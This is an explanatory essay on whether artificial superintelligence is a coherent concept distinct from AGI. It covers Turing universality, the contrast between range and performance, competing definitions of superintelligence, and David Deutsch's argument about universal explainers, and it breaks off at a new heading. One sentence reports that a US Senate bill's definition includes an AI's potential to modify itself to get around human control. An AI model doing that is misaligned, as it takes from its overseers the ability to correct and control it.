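# Is artificial superintelligence a coherent concept, distinct from general intelligence?

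## General intelligence, superintelligence and universality

Researchers disagree about whether there is a further stage beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many expect one, artificial superintelligence (ASI), and some of them forecast when it will arrive. Others hold that no such stage exists. An AGI is a system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far better than humans across virtually all cognitive domains, wording that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. AISafety.info, an introductory website, ranks superintelligence as by far the highest of the usual milestones for AI.

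In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off at or near the human level, at least once many AI systems work together. They describe four routes beyond that level: more computing power for existing designs, new designs, large collectives of AI agents, and AI systems that speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

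David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, denies that there is a stage beyond general intelligence. In Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that a computer program could be an AGI, but "the maximum it could possibly be is an AGI". In an earlier essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch rejects the worry that humans might one day be to AGIs as insects are to humans. He argues that a human brain can think anything an AGI can, within limits of speed and memory that technology could even out. He bases this argument on the theory of computation.

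### Turing machines and the universal machine

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide whether any given statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has a proof. To do this, he first had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. He did so by describing an imaginary device, which the logician Alonzo Church soon named the Turing machine.

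The device has an endless paper tape divided into squares, with one symbol to a square. It reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states, which work like the settings on a dial. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write in the square, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to switch to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has a very small example, a machine that writes 0 1 0 1 and so on without end. Every square of its tape starts out as 0, and two rules do all the work:

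- In state 1, reading 0: write 0, move right, switch to state 2.
- In state 2, reading 0: write 1, move right, switch to state 1.

This machine can do nothing else. Turing then noticed that its rules are text, so a different machine could read them off a tape and carry them out. He devised a code in which DA stands for state 1, DAA for state 2, D alone for the symbol 0, DC for the symbol 1, and R for a move to the right. The first rule above becomes DADDRDAA and the second becomes DAADDCRDA.

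A machine that can run any other machine from such a description is a universal machine. Its tape starts with the coded rules at one end, and further along it keeps a series of snapshots of the machine it is imitating, each recording the symbols so far, the position on the tape and the current state. Suppose the latest snapshot shows 0 1 0 on the tape, with the imitated machine in state 2 and reading a fresh 0. The universal machine compares "state 2, reading 0" with the start of each coded rule until it finds the match, DAADDCRDA. It marks the rest of that rule, which means write 1, move right and switch to state 1. Then it copies out a new snapshot with those changes, which shows 0 1 0 1 and state 1, and repeats the cycle.

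The universal machine's own rules cover only clerical work, such as finding, comparing, copying and erasing letters, and none of them concerns alternating 0s and 1s. If someone replaces the coded text with the coded rules of a machine that adds numbers, the same universal machine adds numbers. Computational universality is this ability to run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory.

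Deutsch pointed out to Walker that a laptop differs from a universal Turing machine only in that it has finite memory and will eventually break. He also gave the example of washing machines, which half a century ago were controlled by custom circuits that could do nothing else. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to program a universal computer to do the washing. Pinker objected that nobody should try to play video games on that chip. Deutsch partly agreed, saying that input and output hardware does not become universal in the same way, even where the computation behind it does.

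Universality is also more limited than the word suggests. A universal machine can be programmed to do a task, but its universality does not supply the program. Deutsch himself called the missing knowledge "the main thing it would lack". A universal machine also cannot answer every question. Turing proved that no Turing machine, however long it runs, can determine for every Turing machine whether that machine will ever print a particular symbol.

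### The Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that some Turing machine can calculate anything that an "effective" method can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, this is one particular sense of computing. An effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person with only paper and pencil could carry it out, at least in principle, without insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example.

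Logicians have usually treated this as a thesis and not a theorem, because "needs no insight" is an informal phrase and a proof needs exact ones. The evidence for it is still strong. Church reached his definition independently of Turing, through repeated substitution in formulas, and other logicians tried different approaches, but all of these definitions define exactly the same set of functions. A Turing machine can also compute every function examined so far that has an effective method. Kurt Gödel, whose work on the limits of proof preceded Turing's, thought Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and seems to have been persuaded only when he saw Turing's definition.

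The Church-Turing thesis is about people who calculate by rote. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing set out to describe that work. A stronger claim is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain. Both sides of the argument over superintelligence rely on something like this stronger claim. Genewein and colleagues assume it when they discuss the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, and Deutsch uses it to argue that AGI must be possible. Neither the thesis nor the stronger claim is about understanding, so getting from computation to understanding requires a further argument.

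### Range and performance

Turing gave his machines unlimited tape and time so that a function would not count as uncomputable merely because a machine ran out of either. As a result, what is computable in theory can differ greatly from what is computable in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

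Minds have the same gap between range and performance. A mind's range is everything it could do or understand with unlimited time and memory, while its performance is what it achieves with the time, memory and data it has.

A new laptop might convert a home video in four minutes. A fifteen-year-old laptop running the same program might need two hours, and an external drive because its own memory is too small, but it would produce an identical file. For this program, the two laptops differ in degree. They have the same range but very different performance, and the old one can make up the difference with more time and memory. A pocket calculator that can't load programs differs from both laptops in kind. Its range is smaller, and it could not convert the video however much time and memory it had.

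A difference in degree can still matter a great deal. If the video has to be ready in ten minutes, the old laptop is useless. A mind that worked like a human one but ran a million times faster would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and a human would have no chance against it in any contest with a deadline. By the definition used here, it would still differ from the human mind only in degree.

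Deutsch uses "range" in much the same way. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he told Patel that only speed and memory limit the programs humans can run. He illustrated these limits with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities. A person could not finish some versions of it in the age of the universe. As an example of a difference in kind, he cited a view that he rejects and attributes to the astronomer Martin Rees. Humans can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes cannot, and on this view some extraterrestrial might comprehend a theory beyond quantum mechanics that humans could not, no matter how much hardware they added to their brains.

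People often conflate general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public dispute about general intelligence in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers, LeCun and Demis Hassabis. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, and that a system with that architecture can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also conceded that any finite system has to specialise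 to some degree. Both men could be right on this point, because LeCun's example concerns how well people perform a task, while Hassabis's reply concerns the range of things a system can learn.

### Three questions about coherence

Pinker told Walker that he calls AGI an incoherent concept because people treat intelligence as a kind of magic, or as a substance of which Einstein had more than the average person. He thinks of it as a set of algorithms that solve some problems in some environments and not others. He later added that specialised machines are more efficient, and that he doubts anyone needs a general one. That is an objection to the usefulness of AGI rather than to the coherence of the concept. The word "incoherent" is loose enough to cover both objections, and applied to superintelligence it can express at least three separate doubts.

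One question is whether superintelligence can be defined without contradiction. There is no "largest whole number", because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one, and a definition of superintelligence might hide a similar flaw. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that general intelligence does not exist, artificial or natural, because different abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but the same changeability makes them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs hold for every possible system, no system could be the best possible at everything, though a definition that only requires a system to beat humans might still be coherent. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026)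 raise a related objection to AGI. They ask whether humans are truly general, and they judge AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI even in its most coherent formulation.

Another doubt is whether "superintelligence" names a new kind of mind or only more of the existing kind. The definitions of range and performance matter most here. Genewein and colleagues list the advantages that digital systems have over brains: faster input and output, faster processing, larger working memory, freedom to move between computers, perfect copying, and the sharing of experience between copies. Most of these are advantages in performance. A person could accept them all and still deny that the result is a new kind of mind. Anyone who thinks it is one has to add another claim, for instance that the machine would have concepts no human could ever grasp.

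Superintelligence may be a coherent concept and still be too vague to forecast. "Tall building" involves no contradiction, but nobody can say when a city got its first one without choosing a minimum height. AGI has the same problem. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes four scholars at its San Diego campus who concluded that current language models already count as AGI by reasonable standards. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" and notes that serious people claimed it had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. A forecast of the time between AGI and superintelligence needs a date for each, so vagueness about either makes the forecast vague. Genewein and colleagues accept loose definitions because they treat intelligence as a continuum, where the exact position of a threshold matters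 little. That is reasonable for studying possible routes from one region of the continuum to another, but forecasting a year requires a specific threshold.

A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Deutsch rejects the idea of a new kind of mind, but he could still consistently expect machines that think far faster than any unaided human. An engineer might define superintelligence as beating the best human specialist on each of five hundred fixed tests. That definition is coherent, and forecasters could estimate when a machine will meet it, but such a machine might have the same range as a person. A philosopher might believe that minds with concepts humans cannot grasp are possible, but that no human test could ever establish that one existed.

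## What definitions of superintelligence require

Every serious definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people, and they differ mainly in how they set up the comparison. A full definition must specify which people the machine is compared with, on which tasks, how far ahead it must be, and which tools the people may use. It must also specify whether the machine has to differ from people in kind or a large difference in degree is enough. Most definitions leave at least one of these points open.

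### Beating any individual

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's argument about self-improving machines starts from the fact that designing machines is one of those activities. His standard is high because the best person differs from one activity to the next. The machine has to beat the best composer at composing and the best number theorist at number theory, although it only has to beat one person at a time.

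In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that performs far better than humans in virtually every domain people care about. He excluded the chess program Deep Fritz because it is clever only at chess. The definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means ordinary people or the best ones. In his 1998 definition, Bostrom compared superintelligence with the best human brains, and later in the 2014 book he again refers to the best current human minds.

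The word "virtually" allows for the few tasks at which people will probably always have an advantage, such as reporting what they are feeling. Without this allowance, one such task would disqualify a machine that was far ahead in everything else. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes no such allowance and describes superintelligent agents as better than humans at any task. But the allowance makes the definition vaguer. Toner cites a warning by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that people can interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways. Toner considers superintelligence as fuzzy a concept as AGI but still useful, because today's systems are not yet close enough to it for the differences between definitions to cause confusion.

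*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) replaces such phrases with percentiles. It rates a system by the share of skilled adults the system can match or beat. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system, at the top level, outperforms everyone. A system that is Superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, is an ASI. The percentiles make the comparison more exact, but they remove the requirement to be far ahead. A machine that narrowly beat the best human at every task would reach the top level but would not meet Good's or Bostrom's definition.

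The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the statement concerns AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

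"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, told CBS News that a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people combined "would certainly count", but he didn't say whether anything less would. The difference between the two readings is large because no single person can design and build a modern airliner, so a machine could be better than every individual engineer and still be far less capable than an aircraft manufacturer.

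### Looser uses in law, government and business

A US Senate bill sets a lower bar than the researchers do. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025 to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. In ETO AGORA's copy of the bill, an "artificial superintelligence" can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, and can "match or exceed" human performance across most domains or tasks. LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, lists another characteristic, the potential to modify itself to get around human control. A system must have all of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them. But its cognitive ability only has to match that of humans, which is the usual bar for AGI.

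A later bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence altogether. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes in its definition any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A ban in those terms would also cover AGI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition from the bill's launch on 23 September 2026, which requires the system to exceed humans across most domains.

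Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity. This second criterion concerns danger rather than general intelligence, so a system might meet it with a few specialised skills, such as hacking or designing pathogens, and be worse than most people at everything else. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI is triggered by training that uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A regulator could check that number against a company's records, but the superintelligence ban has no criterion as easy to check. According to Landes, the Senate and House versions were both still in committee in November 2026.

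The White House uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems, such as spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A White House fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* justifies the name by "the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today", a claim about present systems rather than a future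 stage.

The order has little legal effect so far. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private companies. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence", but only Congress could adopt one. In the meantime, a federal report about an agency's use of "Super Intelligence" may describe only ordinary software, so it is not in itself evidence that machines have surpassed people.

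Companies use the word loosely too. *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), a letter by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, describes an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals, but does not specify how capable it must be. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025), from Microsoft's AI division, describes a system that diagnoses difficult medical cases. Even if that system outperforms every doctor, Bostrom's definition excludes it for the same reason it excludes Deep Fritz. OpenAI's leaders have stayed closer to Bostrom's definition. *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, uses the word for future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI.

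### The Google DeepMind threshold

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar, although they don't claim it is exact. Their ASI must outperform large groups of experts, not just individuals, on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, comparable to an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform this group in a tenth of the time or less.

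Genewein and colleagues chose a fixed date because people can do more as their tools, textbooks and education improve, so a machine that was ahead of them in one decade might not be ahead in the next. In the extreme case, people could never fall behind, because they could build an ASI and have it do any task for them. The researchers consider this contrary to the spirit of the definition, so they restrict the experts to 2010 technology and ten years of work, which they judge too little to build an ASI first. As a rough check on that judgement, the field of AI started with 2010 technology and by 2020 had produced GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent text but was nowhere near superintelligent.

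Most other definitions don't specify whether the humans used for comparison may use tools. Good did not say whether the clever man in his definition could use a computer. Morris and colleagues discussed the question and said the answer depends on the task. For example, they thought it more informative to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who has none.

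Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that doesn't depend on a date, which they call "human obsolescence". Under this definition, a system is an ASI if it performs practically as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. A pocket calculator already passes an equivalent test for long division, because human help would not improve its results. The test would be much harder to pass for scientific research. A system might work far faster than any institute and still fail if the people working with it sometimes noticed a promising idea that it had missed.

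This bar is higher than the 2010 one because the humans can now use the ASI itself and need only improve on its work somewhere. The authors prefer the 2010 version, partly because "obsolescence" is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could add no useful thinking to such a system, they would still be needed to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

A large enough quantity of ordinary expert thinking could meet the 2010 threshold. Suppose the human group has 20,000 members who work for ten years, putting in 200,000 years of work in total. Suppose also that a company runs 40,000 copies of an AI system that is exactly as good as a human expert in every field but thinks ten times as fast. In one year, the copies do the equivalent of 400,000 years of human work. If they coordinate as well as the humans do, they should outperform them on most problems that don't depend on slow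 physical experiments. Yet no copy could understand anything that a human expert could not. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

They also mention a milder case, a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks but never above it. Because no human is an expert in everything, its breadth alone would put it ahead of any individual. They accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between AGI and ASI as they define them.

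### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom recognised that very different systems could meet his general definition, and he described three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, the simulated person could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

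A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom illustrates it with an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, which has the same communication technology as Earth but a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has about 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom counts its civilisation as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence, even though all its members are human.

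A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. This form is harder to define, and Bostrom explains it mainly by comparison. Chimpanzees and dolphins would not do human science even if they thought faster or there were more of them, because they lack abilities such as complex language. Some people have normal general intelligence but a specific deficit, such as an inability to recognise melodies. Bostrom suggests that all humans may unknowingly have comparable deficits, because some possible mental abilities never evolved. A mind with such abilities might be as far above humans as humans are above other animals.

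### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the problems it can solve itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes whatever it could achieve by first building something more capable. He argues that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A speed superintelligence, for example, could devote the equivalent of thousands of years of research to designing a mind of higher quality.

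Bostrom applies the same reasoning to humans and concludes that if people can eventually build any of the three forms of superintelligence, their indirect reach is in the same class as a superintelligence's. He adds that the three forms would still be much closer to one another than to humans, since any of them could build the others far sooner than people could build the first.

On Bostrom's account, a species that can build a superintelligence can eventually bring about whatever the superintelligence can. This is close to the universality view, and Deutsch could accept nearly all of it. Both men also put humans in the same category as any future superintelligence, and chimpanzees in a different one.

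Their views still differ in two ways. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if people can build a superintelligence, while Deutsch believes that human minds are universal whether or not anyone ever builds one. More importantly, indirect reach is about getting a result, and Deutsch's claim is about understanding it. If a laboratory builds a machine that proves a theorem, and no human can follow the proof, then the theorem was within the laboratory's indirect reach even though nobody there understands why it is true. Natural selection is an even clearer case, because it produced humans, who may one day produce a superintelligence, without ever understanding anything. Equal indirect reach is therefore weaker than equal range, and someone who thinks that some ideas are permanently beyond human understanding can consistently accept Bostrom's conclusion.

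Genewein and colleagues also exclude indirect reach with their 2010 date. People who build an ASI and have it do a task are using their indirect reach. When the tools are fixed and there is a deadline, only direct reach counts, and humans could fall short of an ASI's direct reach by an enormous margin.

Bostrom finds it harder to rank the three forms by direct reach. Speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order, while a collective is better at problems that divide into parts or need many different skills. He suspects that quality would be the most powerful form in some vague sense, because more workers can't always replace a better one. For example, an office building full of mediocre writers might never produce a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which one person wrote.

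### Difference in kind or in degree

The table lists the main definitions. In the last column, "degree" means that a machine with the same range as a human could meet the definition.

| Definition | Compared with | Tasks | Margin | Tools the humans may use | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any individual | All intellectual activities | Far ahead | Not stated | Degree |
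| Bostrom, general definition | Humans, or the best current minds | Virtually all domains of interest | Far ahead | Not stated | Degree |
| Bostrom, speed form | A human mind | Everything a human mind can do | Much faster | Not stated | Degree |
| Bostrom, collective form | Any current mind or organisation | Many very general domains | Far ahead | Current ones | Degree |
| Bostrom, quality form | A human mind | Not stated | At least as fast, vastly smarter | Not stated | Possibly kind |
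| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every skilled adult | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead | Depends on the task | Degree |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans, singly or together | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly ahead | Not stated | Degree |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Virtually all | Better, in a tenth of the time | Those of 2010 | Degree |
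| Genewein and colleagues, human obsolescence | The same system with human help | General intelligence overall | Humans add almost nothing | The ASI itself | Degree |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Humans | Most domains or tasks | None, a match is enough | Not stated | None in cognitive ability |
| Sanders and Casar, wording at launch | Humans | Most domains, or ability to disempower humanity | Any lead | Not stated | Degree |
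| Executive Order 14434 | Nobody | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | None | Not applicable | None |

Most of these definitions require only a difference in degree, because they compare machines and people on tasks that people can already do to some extent. A machine can meet them by being faster, more accurate or more numerous, without having to understand any idea that humans can't grasp. This is also true of the human-obsolescence definition, since the person beside the calculator can do long division but is too slow to help.

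Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might have skills no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. But their top level doesn't require those skills, and a person with the right instruments and software might acquire them.

Deutsch and the forecasters disagree less than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superhuman abilities. Deutsch's claim that a program could at most be an AGI is consistent with that definition, because every ASI in their sense is also an AGI.

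Quality superintelligence is the one form whose definition might require a difference in kind from human intelligence. If humans differ from chimpanzees in the range of ideas they can think, and a quality superintelligence stands to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees, then it too must differ in kind. But Bostrom writes only that such a mind could solve problems beyond the direct reach of the other forms "for all practical purposes", and a problem that would take humans a billion years is also out of reach in that sense. "Vastly smarter" could also mean better judgement about which ideas to pursue, which would save a great deal of time without making any new idea thinkable. The definition requires a difference in kind only if we also assume that humans could never think some ideas, however much time and memory they had, and Deutsch rejects that assumption.

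## Deutsch's argument that no mind can out-explain a human

Deutsch gave his fullest case that no idea is permanently beyond human understanding in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued parts of it again in the essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, and in the interview with Patel, where he divided it into one half about hardware and one about software. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

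1. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory.
2. A human brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
3. Humans can extend their speed and memory with whatever technology a rival mind uses.
4. The ability to create explanations comes from a program, and does not depend on any special material.
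5. This ability is all or nothing. A mind that can create explanations at all can, in principle, create and understand any explanation that can be understood.
6. Humans have this ability.
7. Therefore no AGI or extraterrestrial could understand something that humans could never understand.

Deutsch also believes that every interesting problem has a solution. He told Patel that this is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. His conclusion that no mind can out-explain a human doesn't depend on it, because if some questions had no answer that any mind could understand, machines would be no more able to answer them than humans.

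### The brain as a universal computer

In a September 2025 episode of *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the software company Sana, Deutsch argued that the brain is a universal computer. A person can imitate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so the brain must have at least that much computing power. It can't have more, he said, because no model of computation is more powerful than the universal Turing machine.

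In a passage of *Creative Blocks* quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Deutsch writes that the claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical object was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. He qualified this in Naval Ravikant's podcast *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), where he said that the proof holds if quantum theory is true. He also told Patel that physicists already know quantum theory to be false, and that a better theory will replace it. The proof's dependence on quantum theory matters little for the dispute over superintelligence, because Genewein and colleagues assume much the same thing as Deutsch about brains and computers.

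Deutsch also answers the more common worry that some thoughts need special hardware. He imagines someone born without the part of the brain that produces love. In other people, that part communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and changes in chemical concentrations. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and a person fitted with it could then feel love. Deutsch thinks the same reasoning applies to a brain part that produces mathematical insight, and to anything an extraterrestrial might have that humans lack.

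### Following a program without understanding it

If a brain with enough memory can run any program, it can run a superintelligence's program too. But this doesn't show that a person could understand what the program computes. A clerk could work through it by hand for millions of years, copying and erasing symbols, without learning anything about its subject.

Deutsch gave a small example of the difference on *Strange Loop*. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list faster than any ordinary computer could. Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, said he can go through the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it works.

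When one of the hosts asked how such small brains could understand everything, Deutsch replied that pencil and paper, or a computer, solve that problem. He quoted a remark he attributes to Einstein, that he and his pencil are cleverer than he is alone. This is a good answer when a person only needs to keep track of more details than the brain can hold, but it is less convincing when the tools do all the thinking.

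Deutsch makes this difficulty worse in *Creative Blocks*, where he writes that the person is the running program, not the computer it runs on. Suppose a woman with endless paper carries out an alien mathematician's program by hand. By Deutsch's principle, she has become the hardware for a second person, the alien, who understands the new mathematics while she only copies symbols.

Deutsch can accept this, because he doesn't think people learn by receiving programs. He holds that a learner has to guess what someone else means, then correct the guess using that person's speech and behaviour as clues. The woman could therefore learn the alien's theory only by working it out again in her own mind. The hardware half of the argument doesn't establish that she could do this for every theory, so the conclusion depends on the software half. Deutsch himself says that a brain, a chess engine and a large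 language model have the same universality in their hardware, but he thinks only the brain runs a program that creates explanations.

### Explanations and the jump to universality

Deutsch defines an explanation as an account of what exists, what it does, and how and why, so a correct prediction alone is not an explanation. A good explanation is also hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts.

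His best-known illustration is the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could use different gods with different motives, and the myth would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. Nobody can adjust this explanation to give both hemispheres summer in July, because the tilt that points the north towards the Sun points the south away from it.

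Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people create explanations by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing, looking for faults in the guess, and guessing again. He told Naval that mutations are also guesses, but that natural selection can only move in small steps, and every step has to be a living organism. An aircraft designer can suggest a completely different tail in one sentence, and an engineer can find what is wrong with it before anyone builds it. If they had to change the aircraft a little at a time, they would probably produce a series of aircraft that couldn't fly.

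Deutsch added that natural selection will never produce a system for deflecting asteroids. Dangerous asteroids arrive only once every few million years, too rarely for natural selection to favour organisms with the beginnings of a defence. People can design one because they can think about an impact that has not happened yet. This ability to reach any idea and criticise it is what he said he means by calling people universal.

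*The Beginning of Infinity* has a chapter on what Deutsch calls the jump to universality. People improve a system for some limited purpose, and at some point a small change makes it cover everything in its domain. Number systems are one of his examples. The largest basic Roman numeral is M, for one thousand, so a scribe using only the basic symbols needs a thousand Ms to write one million. Adding symbols for larger numbers would help temporarily, but with any fixed set of such symbols, large enough numbers would still need impractically long rows.

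On Deutsch's view, a superintelligence could think faster and more compactly than humans, but it could not reach any ideas that humans can't. The difference is like that between two numeral systems. The system that came from India can write any whole number compactly, using ten symbols and a rule that each place is worth ten times the place to its right, so no later system can have a greater range. Programmers often use sixteen symbols instead, which shortens 255 to FF but doesn't let them write any whole number that they couldn't write with ten.

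### Whether minds make the same jump

Deutsch thinks minds made such a jump when they became able to create explanations. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on Substack, quotes him as saying "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". In *Creative Blocks* he offers some evidence that the change was small. He argues that since humans have this ability and apes do not, its instructions must be in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

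However, a small change with large effects does not have to lead to universality. *The Beginning of Infinity* itself discusses a number system that fell short of it. In the third century BC, Archimedes devised a system for naming enormous numbers so that he could estimate how many grains of sand would fill the universe. It went far beyond ordinary Greek numerals but stopped at a one followed by eighty quadrillion zeros. Human thought might similarly go far beyond ape thought and still have a limit that nobody has come near. The DNA evidence fits that possibility as well as it fits Deutsch's view.

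Anyone can check that the place-value system is universal, because its rule shows how to write the next number, and Turing established that his machine was universal by writing out its instructions. Nobody can do the same for explaining, because nobody knows how the program that does it works. Deutsch agrees, and told Naval that proving anything about AGI is impossible without a theory of AGI. A journalist had attributed to him the claim that Popper proved AI can't be superintelligent, but Deutsch denied having made it.

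Some of Deutsch's supporters overlook this gap. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* presents universal explainers as a consequence of the Church-Turing thesis. The universality of computation may suggest that explanation is universal too, but it doesn't imply it.

Deutsch's own case depends on a principle he gave Patel, that anyone who calls something impossible needs to explain why it is impossible. Mathematicians have such explanations for undecidable statements, which no method can settle, and those explanations have definite consequences. If the laws of physics turned out to contain a function that no computer could evaluate, physicists' predictions would suffer, but they could still name the function, study its properties and understand the laws. People who claim that some idea is forever closed to humans usually don't explain why. On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch compared believing in such inaccessible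 realms to believing that the top of Mount Olympus is out of reach because supernatural beings live there.

This is a reasonable reply to someone who asserts, without giving reasons, that humans could never understand a particular idea. It works less well against someone who only doubts that human understanding is unlimited. Evolution gave humans limited eyesight and memory, and it could also have limited the concepts they can form without anything supernatural being involved. The claim that explanation has no upper limit needs explaining as much as the opposite claim does. By Deutsch's account, that explanation would have to come from a theory of creativity that nobody has yet found.

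Patel questioned whether creativity is all or nothing. He described a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a countertop and jumping at the handle, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have had an idea and tested it. If cats have a limited kind of creativity, he said, humans might have a limited kind too. Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that turns new surroundings into suitable behaviour, and that the same program would make the next cat do the same in the same situation. A cat can't tell a story, which he thinks takes the same kind of creativity as forming an explanation.

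Deutsch may be right about the cat, but the sharp boundary he draws is hard to test. Until there is a theory of creativity, he can say that a sophisticated program produces any clever behaviour that falls short of explanation, so no animal could count as a partial case. He himself called a related step in his argument a guess, namely that a surgeon with enough knowledge could install a human mind's program in an ape's brain.

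A sharp boundary might also mark something other than explanation. *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, an essay on Substack, draws one between systems that regenerate the conditions for their own existence, such as cells, and systems that don't, such as clocks. This is a clear difference in kind, but cells explain nothing, so the essay has to add further conditions, such as sufficient complexity, to account for minds.

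### AGIs as people

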